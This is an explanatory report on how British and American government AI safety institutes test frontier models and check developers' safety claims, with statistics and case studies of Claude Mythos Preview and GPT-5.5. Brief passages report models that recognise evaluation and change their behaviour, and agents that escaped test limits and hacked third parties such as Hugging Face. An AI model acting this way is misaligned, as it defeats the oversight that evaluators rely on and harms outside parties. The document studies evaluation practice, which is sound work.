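# Government AI safety institutes as independent checkers of developers' safety claims

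## What the institutes are and what checking a developer's claim involves

Government AI safety institutes test advanced AI models, mostly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm and for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. Governments began setting them up in late 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have agreements with leading AI companies that let their staff test some models before public release. This access matters because most of what outsiders know about a new model's risks comes from the company that made it.

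In a hypothetical but common situation, a company has trained a model but not yet released it. The company publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model, what risks it found and what protections it added. In the section on hacking, the company reports that the model solved 4 of 40 difficult tasks, with ten attempts at each, and concludes that the model would be of little help to someone trying to break into a business's network. A university researcher who doubts the figure cannot test the model. Outside the company, only AISI, CAISI or a private evaluator could test it, and only if the company has given them access.

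MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, by the time it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hacking is a realistic subject for such an evaluation, since Anthropic had confirmed that it was talking to US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

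### AISI and CAISI

AISI formed around the time of the first global summit on AI safety, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible ministry had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. At the summit, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model (among the most capable of its day) before release.

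The UK's AI Security Institute began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its stated mission in its first year was to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier systems. The mission is now to build a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, with an emphasis on national security and public safety, and this change is relevant to the institute's independence. Legally, the institute is a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Hogarth noted in 2024 that the UK had not yet passed new legislation on AI, so the institute started work without an AI statute and depended on companies' agreement.

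The American body has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the autumn of 2023 and set it up in early 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Companies shared details of their models with it voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

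On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact day is unclear, but the change seems to have come within two weeks of the order, since Reuters used the new name on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre signed its agreements and published its assessments as CAISI, which is also the less confusing name.

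NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six parts to the centre's present mandate. Staff are to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. They are also to assess foreign models, help industry write voluntary standards, coordinate with other agencies, and represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The mandate does not include checking developers' claims, though the centre's results can still bear on those claims as a by-product of its other work. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* puts checking developers' claims first in its list of what outside evaluators are for.

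Neither body licenses models. AISI's staff wrote in the same piece that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system, meaning to give confident assurance that it is safe. Reuters described CAISI as having a role in the US administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, but its mandate gives it no power to approve or refuse a release. Access to models came into dispute in 2026. When the centre took the CAISI name, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that lawmakers still had to make sure it had "sufficient resources and authority".

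The two institutes also belong to an international network. In April 2024 the British and American ministers signed a memorandum of understanding (a written agreement, usually not legally binding) to work together on testing. A month later AISI announced a partnership with Canada's institute, with the goal of creating a network of such bodies. That network now exists as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST announced that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement.

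### What a developer's claim is about

A claim in a system card concerns a particular version of a model. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints with the same product name can behave differently.

The claim also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. This work, called elicitation, includes rewording the instructions, adjusting settings, giving the model extra training on similar problems, and building software that lets it use tools and retry after errors. A score of 4 out of 40 therefore reflects both the model and the elicitation. AI Security Institute staff wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim that their own methods matched the best performance a determined user might get. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score will be too high,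 so careful testers keep the two sets of tasks separate.

Safeguards are protections that limit what users can get from a model: training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A claim that a model cannot do something is about its capability, while a claim that it will not do it for a member of the public is about its safeguards. A tester who measures capability with safeguards active may mistake a refusal for an inability, so developers sometimes give testers a version of the model altered to refuse fewer requests.

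### Four ways to check it

People use "replication" for several different activities. To check the fictional company's claim, an institute could re-analyse the company's data, rerun the company's test, run its own test, or review the company's argument. The claim includes a number (4 of 40) and a conclusion (little help to an attacker), and a check can confirm one without testing the other.

For a re-analysis, the company hands over its records of all 400 attempts and the institute scores them again. Staff might find that on six of the 36 unsolved tasks the simulated target computer never started, so every attempt failed for reasons unrelated to the model. The correct figure would then be 4 of 34, about 12% instead of 10%, with six tasks untested. Re-analysis takes few resources, and someone who reads the transcripts can also see how close the model came and whether an automatic grader missed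 a success. But it depends entirely on the records, so if the company ran the whole test three times and kept the lowest score, the 400 transcripts would not show it.

A rerun produces new data. The institute takes the same checkpoint, 40 tasks, prompts and tools, and makes ten attempts at each task. Models respond differently from one attempt to the next, so the institute might count three solved tasks, or six, without contradicting the company's result. A count of twenty would need an explanation. Reruns reveal lucky results, selective reporting and mistakes in the set-up, but not a bad test. If the company's prompts were clumsy, the institute will use the same prompts and get the same low score, and readers may think the matching scores are stronger evidence than they are.

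In an own-test check, the institute designs its own tasks instead of using the company's. It might put the model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an attack in many steps. If the model gets through the whole network in two attempts out of ten, the company's conclusion is in serious doubt, even though "4 of 40" may be correct. A failure in the range is weaker evidence, because the institute's staff may have had too little time to learn how to get the best performance from the model. The AI Security Institute planned its own testing in tiers for this reason. Quick automated tests, with quality checks and reporting, took one to two weeks and gave low confidence that they had found the model's best performance. The deepest tier, in which specialists probe the model by hand and researchers may compare people working with and without AI help, could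 take several weeks. When the institute's result differs from the company's, it is hard to tell why, because the tasks, prompts and computing budget have usually all changed at once.

In a review, the institute's experts read the company's evidence and ask whether the conclusion follows from it, without testing the model themselves. Here they might ask whether the 40 tasks resemble an attack on a business network. AISI's staff have found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score on, say, code-breaking puzzles is a poor guide to what the model could do in other areas. They might also ask why the company tested the model alone when its conclusion is about a person using the model. Rerunning the tests would not expose either gap, but a reviewer has to trust the company's figure of 4.

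Only the rerun is replication in the narrow sense. For judging safety, though, the institute's own tests are often more useful, because the public cares much more about whether attackers get help than about the 40 tasks themselves.

All four checks are better at overturning the company's conclusion than at establishing it. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University explains why in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which separates showing that a system has an ability from showing that a hazardous behaviour is absent. One well-documented success is enough to show an ability, but a behaviour is absent only if it would not appear under conditions nobody has tried, and a finite set of tests cannot cover them all. Navaie adds that an advanced model may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so even a clean pass is open to doubt.

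Outside checks appear to be rare in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems' aims compatible with human values. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and Navaie coded it alone, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. The papers were also research articles, not system cards, so the result is only background to the institutes' work.

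### When a check counts as independent replication

To verify a developer's claim, an institute has to test the version of the model that the claim is about. This is difficult before a release because the company may still be training the model. The institute may test an earlier checkpoint than the one in the system card, and the public may get a later one than either. Any difference between the institute's scores and the company's could then come from the extra training. Safeguards can change even faster, since a company can alter a filter without changing the model.

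To rerun a developer's test, an institute needs the tasks, prompts, tools, scoring rule and token budget, which is the maximum amount of text the model may process in one attempt. It can run its own test without these details, but it will struggle to explain why its results differ from the developer's. Readers equally need the details of the institute's method.

The result of a test depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Evaluators write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A company that reports pass@10 and an institute that reports pass@1 can therefore correctly publish very different figures for the same model. A few failures are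 weak evidence that a model is safe, because real attackers can keep trying. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and it takes about a hundred straight failures to lower that limit to 3%.

The institute must also be free to report a result that contradicts the company. If it could publish only with the company's consent, and the company consented only to results that supported its claim, readers would see agreement whether the claim was true or false and would learn almost nothing from it. The same problem arises even if the company suppresses nothing, as long as readers cannot tell whether it has.

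Finally, the checker should have no stake in the answer, whereas the company clearly does. AISI's staff argued for outside evaluators largely on the grounds that such evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for. Neither institute earns money when a model goes on sale, but governments have other interests. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards for the technology it evaluates, and both institutes need the companies' goodwill to get access to their next models.

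## Four views of what the institutes can do

People disagree, even within government, about whether the institutes meet these conditions. British ministers present AISI as an independent tester, while its own staff put at least as much weight on working with the companies. Some MPs praise the institute but doubt that any body can properly check a company whose permission it needs. Other people would give the job to licensed private firms or to evaluators who work inside the companies.

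### Independent checkers already at work

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that AISI "conducts independent testing of leading AI systems", both before and after deployment. The factsheet accompanied AISI's first public overview of two years of testing. Officials promised a clear and authoritative picture of what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, said the institute's job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science", Computer Weekly reported.

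Ministers rely on AISI's results. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited AISI's measurements when he told Parliament that models' hacking abilities were growing quickly (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). On 30 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, how Britain would cope with AI that improves itself. Burnham read MPs part of a letter that had arrived from AISI the day before, about companies using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

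One argument for this view is that a government tester can put every company's models through the same tests, which no single developer can do. The AI Security Institute periodically runs its automated tests on sets of publicly available systems, so it can compare a new model with its rivals, or with human experts or novices. Suppose the fictional company's 40 hacking tasks were unusually hard. Its score of 4 would look reassuring, and nobody outside the company could tell why it was so low. If the same model scored near the top among its competitors on AISI's tasks, the company's conclusion would look doubtful, even though AISI had never seen the 40 tasks. CAISI could make the same comparison, because it has agreements with five American developers and a mandate to assess foreign models too.

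The other argument is that government institutes can use secret information. To judge whether 4 out of 40 matters, a tester needs to know what real attackers find difficult. AISI's staff wrote that working out how a model could lead to harm often takes highly sensitive information about threat actors and their methods, and that state-backed evaluators have a unique ability to use it. According to the factsheet, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies work closely with the institute. However, an institute cannot publish in full a test that draws on secret information, so other researchers cannot repeat it and have to trust the institute, much as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

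AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, is probably the best example of its value as a checker. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, describes AISI as the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety. Within a week AISI had published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The article adds that governments don't want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, which is a good reason to value a tester that publishes its findings.

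Anthropic had already decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release, so AISI's finding matched the developer's own warning. The episode is good evidence that AISI can get a model and report on it quickly, but much weaker evidence about the harder case, in which a developer claims that a model is safe and a government tester finds that it is not.

The word "independent" is also used loosely. Ministers use it to mean that civil servants, not the company, ran the test, and an institute that runs its own tests easily meets that standard. But a test of a model checks the developer's claim only when somebody compares the result with the developer's and explains any difference. The factsheet describes AISI's purpose as finding security risks and weaknesses in safeguards, and does not mention checking system cards claim by claim.

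### Partners who find problems early

In its October 2024 list of what outside evaluators are for, AISI puts checking companies' claims first and acting as a "constructive partner to frontier AI developers" second. As a partner, the institute complements the company's own testing by looking for abilities and weaknesses that the company missed. It reports them privately, and the company fixes what it can before releasing the model.

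Suppose that two weeks before release, AISI's specialists find a way of wording requests that gets the fictional company's model to help with a break-in. They tell the company, which retrains the model and adjusts its filters. The specialists try again and can no longer get the model to help. Anyone who cares mainly about preventing break-ins will prefer this to a critical report published a month after launch. Publishing the wording before the fix would also have helped attackers.

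There is some evidence that the approach finds real problems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the science department's annual report, according to which AISI identified "dozens" of vulnerabilities in tests before release. This figure does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many of them the companies fixed.

AISI's staff also had technical reasons for not wanting to act as auditors. An auditor needs a pass-or-fail standard, and the institute hoped to define in advance which test results would put a model over a dangerous threshold, but in 2024 it described this as a long-term ambition. The staff also warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, since graders make errors and the tests do not resemble real use. Human experts can probe a model more deeply, but they usually tried each scenario only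 once, which is not enough to show how often a weakness appears.

Two years later the position had hardly changed. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute wants to work out good practice with the companies, and that practice might later feed into formal technical standards. The paper gave a new reason for urgency, which is that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. If so, a test in the last weeks before release may come too late, and a body that works with developers throughout has a better chance of seeing the danger.

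Outsiders may learn little from this process. In the example, the system card describes the repaired model, so readers never learn that the company's first version failed. If the partnership works well, AISI and the companies will rarely disagree in public, because they will resolve their disagreements by fixing problems privately. But there would also be no public disagreement if AISI had found nothing, or if it had softened its findings to stay on good terms with the companies.

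### A check that needs permission

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity, call AISI "highly effective" but consider its position weak because it relies on the leading labs' goodwill. That goodwill was not enough in September 2026, when, Politico reported, the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Because the request came from a third party, AISI could have lost access even if it had perfect relations with every company.

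A few months earlier, Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland, Oregon, had reached a similar diagnosis more formally in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Rost took six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and rated six existing arrangements on each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. AISI's worst rating was failing, for what Rost calls corrigibility, meaning that some outside body has the authority to correct, constrain or halt the systems it oversees. Labs may withdraw their cooperation whenever they like, and the institute can neither require changes to a model nor block a release it thinks unsafe.

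This rating is less damaging to the idea of replication than it sounds. A scientist who repeats an experiment and gets a different answer can't withdraw the original paper, but the replication is still useful. The accountability rating bears more directly on checking, because accountability requires that somebody can see what the developers do, question them about it and impose consequences. Rost rated AISI "adequate" on accountability, citing its published evaluations and open-source testing software, and rated the developers' own voluntary commitments "failing". By these ratings, AISI improves on companies reporting about themselves.

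Rost also noted that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a lab declines to give AISI a model before release. This gap matters more for replication than AISI's lack of power to block releases, because when AISI publishes nothing about a new model, readers cannot tell whether the institute received it.

Rost's other worry, which a change in the law would not remove, is that models may behave differently when tested. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and a centrifuge does not change its behaviour under inspection. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and adjusted their outputs. A duty to submit models for testing would therefore be necessary but not sufficient. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgements within a framework that the same analyst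 devised. Another person might well move a rating by one step, but the facts about AISI's legal position do not depend on the scale.

British MPs have come to much the same conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but lists ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. These include the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The second contradicts the government's picture. AISI had been testing models for three years, and the MPs still did not think that anyone was independently verifying what developers said. They were also troubled that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

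*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published before the committee's October hearing, lists questions for the four developers. One is whether companies should be allowed to decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, put related questions to Narayan on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government was that developers' pre-release evaluations were robust enough, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

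Rost notes that AISI's scope excludes bias and discrimination, so developers should not expect it to check a claim that a model treats ethnic groups fairly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned about this kind of harm, and its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions. The same document shows that AISI's place in government is unsettled. Since July 2026 the AI minister has sat in both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department, and the science department that housed AISI no longer exists under its old name.

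Legal powers now have supporters inside the state. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), proposed that independent evaluation should become an established requirement of advanced AI development, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports her proposal and the reply. She pointed out that the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI, while AISI gets £80 million. That is £25,000 for every pound AISI gets, though most of the larger sum pays for things AISI does not need to match.

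The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing the next day. He argued that nearly all frontier development happens in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to constrain it and might leave Britain without technology it needs, including for security. The government would rather seek international agreement first, through its G20 presidency in 2027. This is a serious argument against legislating alone. It does not answer the point about replication, however, because Reynolds assumes that companies could respond to a demand for testing by keeping their models out of Britain, and so agrees with the critics that companies have more bargaining power than the government.

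In the United States the complaint is more about secrecy. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and did not release it. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press story that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's tests may be excellent, but if nobody outside government can read the results, they give the public no new reason to believe or doubt a system card.

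### Giving the job to someone else

A growing group of researchers and legislators wants to create a profession of private checkers. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain that AI companies set their own rules and "grade their own homework". They want licensed, expert bodies to assess whether a particular version of a system meets set requirements, and to issue the findings even if they are unfavourable.

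Their diagnosis of present practice resembles that of AISI's critics, and it applies at least as strongly to private evaluators. An outside evaluator usually gets in because a company has invited it or is paying it, so the company controls what the evaluator examines, how long it has and what it may publish. Developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very fast results. Replacing a government institute with a private firm would therefore change little by itself. A law obliging developers to submit to the checks might make a difference, and American states have begun to differ on this. Illinois has required large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California has created an official status for verifiers but does not make any developer use one.

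Two federal proposals would shift the government's role from testing models to licensing the testers. A discussion draft of June 2026 would have CAISI license most of the verifiers that assess frontier models for catastrophic risks, and a bill introduced in July would give the licensing to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for Britain. AISI would help private firms become trusted providers, the firms would all use its testing software, and the national accreditation service would certify them. AISI would need a wider mandate for that. The idea has some appeal for a body that has just lost its access for 17 days, because it could usefully set standards for other testers without seeing each new model first.

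As another alternative, companies have offered to let evaluators in. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent assessors with "employee-like" privileges. Assessors with this access might get everything they need for a re-analysis or a rerun without negotiating each time, and might also notice selective reporting. Kalkar and colleagues point to early tensions over publishing findings and fear that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to serve mainly the companies.

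Jake Taylor, who established the American center and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, focuses on tools rather than institutions. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he says he thinks the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. He wants public, standardised tests with formal reasoning checks built in, and he contrasts two events from the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had hacked third parties during testing, while an OpenAI system produced new mathematics along with proofs that anyone could check.

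Public tests would let many more people repeat a developer's measurements, but they would not suit every safety claim. A mathematical proof contains the evidence needed to check it, whereas a claim that a model would be of little help to someone breaking into computer networks does not. The more realistic a test of that claim is, the less wise it would be to publish it. Somebody would therefore still have to hold the tests for the most dangerous abilities privately, and a government institute is an obvious candidate.

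Private verification also has less of a record to judge. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues concede that much of the necessary structure and knowledge does not yet exist. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in the field's growth. They also cite a survey in which respondents rated a mixture of private verifiers and other mechanisms at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms. Such a mixture seems the most likely outcome anyway, since the American proposals already combine the two.

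### What the evidence can settle

Much of this argument is about facts. Ministers describe AISI as checking developers, while MPs say that nobody verifies developers' claims, and both cannot be right about the same claims. The relevant facts are which statements in which system cards AISI and CAISI have checked, which of the four methods they used, and whether either institute has ever published a result that a developer would have preferred not to see published.

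Access can be examined in the same way. The 17 days in the autumn show that it can fail, but not how often the institutes have received the version of a model that was later released to the public, or how long they had with it. To judge capacity, it is more useful to know whether the institutes' staff, computing power and methods have been good enough to get a model's best performance than to know the size of their budgets.

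The critics' remaining charges concern publication and independence. If the agreements let a company withhold an unwelcome finding, the partnership view may still be right about safety, but the government can't claim to provide an independent check. The institutes also need independence from the government, as the White House's request to the labs and its dealings with CAISI's staff suggest. An institute might be free to contradict a developer but much less free to contradict the government that employs its staff.

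## Capability results: how the institutes' numbers compare with developers'

AISI and CAISI have published capability results for several models whose developers had published their own. The institutes have nearly always used tests they designed or chose themselves, so their results are more useful for checking developers' conclusions than for checking their scores. The clear exceptions are three reruns of public question sets, all on Chinese models that anyone can download.

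In late 2024 AISI and the American institute jointly tested two models before release. They published their evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the tests now matter mainly as a precedent for two governments examining the same commercial model and publishing the results. The 2026 cases allow a much closer comparison with developers' claims.

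### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find weaknesses in software and to build exploits, which are inputs or programs that take advantage of those weaknesses. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Developers usually have a reason to play down danger, but in this case sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating it.

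Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports results on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and the model solved each one on all ten attempts, so Anthropic concluded that the test was now too easy to be informative. The card also reports results on CyberGym, which gives a model a short description of a known weakness in a real open-source program and asks it to reproduce the weakness. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, against 67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

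The third test used the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, with five attempts per group. The software ran without the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, so a success was still far from a usable attack on someone browsing the web. Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. In all, it could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

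Anthropic had also set the model to look for zero-days, weaknesses that a program's makers do not yet know about. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company worried most that the model could combine such weaknesses into complete attacks.

AISI used different tests, described in its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest tier, which AISI calls expert level. No model had completed any expert-level task before April 2025.

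AISI also tested Mythos Preview in a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step takeover of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network and never finished.

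AISI used its own tests, and the results supported Anthropic's general conclusion that the model was a clear step up. They did not cover Anthropic's specific claims. AISI did not report rerunning CyberGym or the Firefox test, and it did not test whether the model could find unknown weaknesses in widely used software. The designers of a capture-the-flag task or a range plant a way in, whereas someone searching a real browser's code can't be sure one exists, and most of what they find will be useless. AISI listed vulnerability discovery on real systems as future work. It limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, because its ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

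Anthropic's system card and AISI's post may also describe largely the same tests. The card reports tests by an unnamed outside partner who had an early snapshot of the model. In them, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed in a range that imitated industrial equipment. The partner's conclusion about small, weakly defended businesses was worded almost the same as AISI's. The partner was quite possibly AISI, although the card puts the expert's time at over 10 hours and AISI puts it at 20. If so, the two documents provide one confirmation rather than two.

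Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, separates an "early" version of Mythos Preview from the "April" version that Glasswing's members received. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the April version was much stronger. People who compared published scores without noticing this came to opposite views about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. AISI later reported that the April version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's original results, including the model's failure to finish Cooling Tower, therefore probably came from the early version and did not apply to the one Anthropic's partners were using.

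CAISI has since produced better evidence on exploits, although it did not present it as a check on Anthropic. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes Mythos Preview as a comparison model. One test, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the weakness, and scores points for how much control its exploit gains. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, with error margins of about one point. That is a large lead on the skill that Cheng and colleagues said had worried them most. On CAISI's capture-the-flag set, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the error margins.

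The claim about finding weaknesses is still in doubt. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found 142% more in April, and 262% more in May, than the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily audited free software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A fair test would give two models the same budget and the same code. CAISI used its vulnerability-discovery benchmark on GPT-5.5, but its published hacking scores for Mythos Preview cover only exploits and capture-the-flag tasks.

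### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the company's own results and those of both institutes, AISI and CAISI. Each institute received a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another with reduced refusals. OpenAI's main claim about hacking was that GPT-5.5's ability was "High" but below "Critical", the top level of the company's risk framework. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

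OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 simulated attack scenarios (93%), up from 73% for GPT-5.4. It counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. AISI ran GPT-5.5 in The Last Ones, and the model finished in 1 of 10 attempts. That 10% is a share of attempts rather than scenarios, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that AISI found the model far weaker than OpenAI did.

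A model with a 10% chance of completing a scenario on each independent attempt has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so OpenAI would probably record a pass. A model with a 4.2% chance per attempt would pass about half the time. The system card includes results under both kinds of rule, some of them from Irregular, a private security firm that also tested the model.

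| Tester | Test | Rule | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 range scenarios | at least one success in 16 trials | 93% of scenarios |
| AISI | The Last Ones (32 steps) | share of attempts completed | 1 of 10 |
| AISI | expert tasks | pass@1 | 66.7% ± 15.9 |
| AISI | expert tasks | pass@5 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |
| Irregular | 11 long attack scenarios | solved at all | 7 of 11 |
| Irregular | the same scenarios | average success rate | 26% |

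Irregular's two rows come from the same runs, but one figure is more than twice the other. AISI's two figures also show that no formula converts one measure into the other. If every expert task had a 66.7% chance of success on each attempt, the model would solve 99.6% of them within five attempts. It solved 90.5%, so some tasks must be much harder for it than others.

The scenarios also differ. OpenAI's set mixes long attacks with short exercises, such as finding which communication channels a network allows or moving between machines with a valid password. AISI's range is one long chain through about 20 machines, and a model that makes a fatal mistake at step 30 fails. I would not expect the numbers to match even if both testers had used the same scoring rule.

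CAISI's part of the card contains no scores. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag tasks and on its vulnerability discovery benchmark, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand. CAISI and other parts of the US government also tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and saw no broad increase over a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without refusing. CAISI used its own tests, and the results fit OpenAI's account of a model somewhat better than its predecessors. Readers have only OpenAI's summary of these results, though CAISI later published the model's scores on other tests when it compared Chinese models with GPT-5.5.

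None of this tests the claim that GPT-5.5 is below Critical. OpenAI's evidence came partly from campaigns lasting several days against real, well-defended software, including browsers. The model found credible weaknesses but never built a complete working exploit. AISI's ranges have no defensive software, so a success there cannot show that a model would beat a hardened target, and a failure there is little evidence about its ability to exploit browsers. AISI's finding that the model might take over a small, badly defended network is compatible with the model being Critical or below it. The institutes' results support OpenAI's account of rising capabilities, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is below Critical, which matters more for safety.

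### When two results really disagree

On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished 3 attempts of 10 and GPT-5.5 finished 1 of 10. That looks like a threefold difference, but ten attempts reveal very little about a model's true success rate. The usual way to express the uncertainty for small samples is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

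[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

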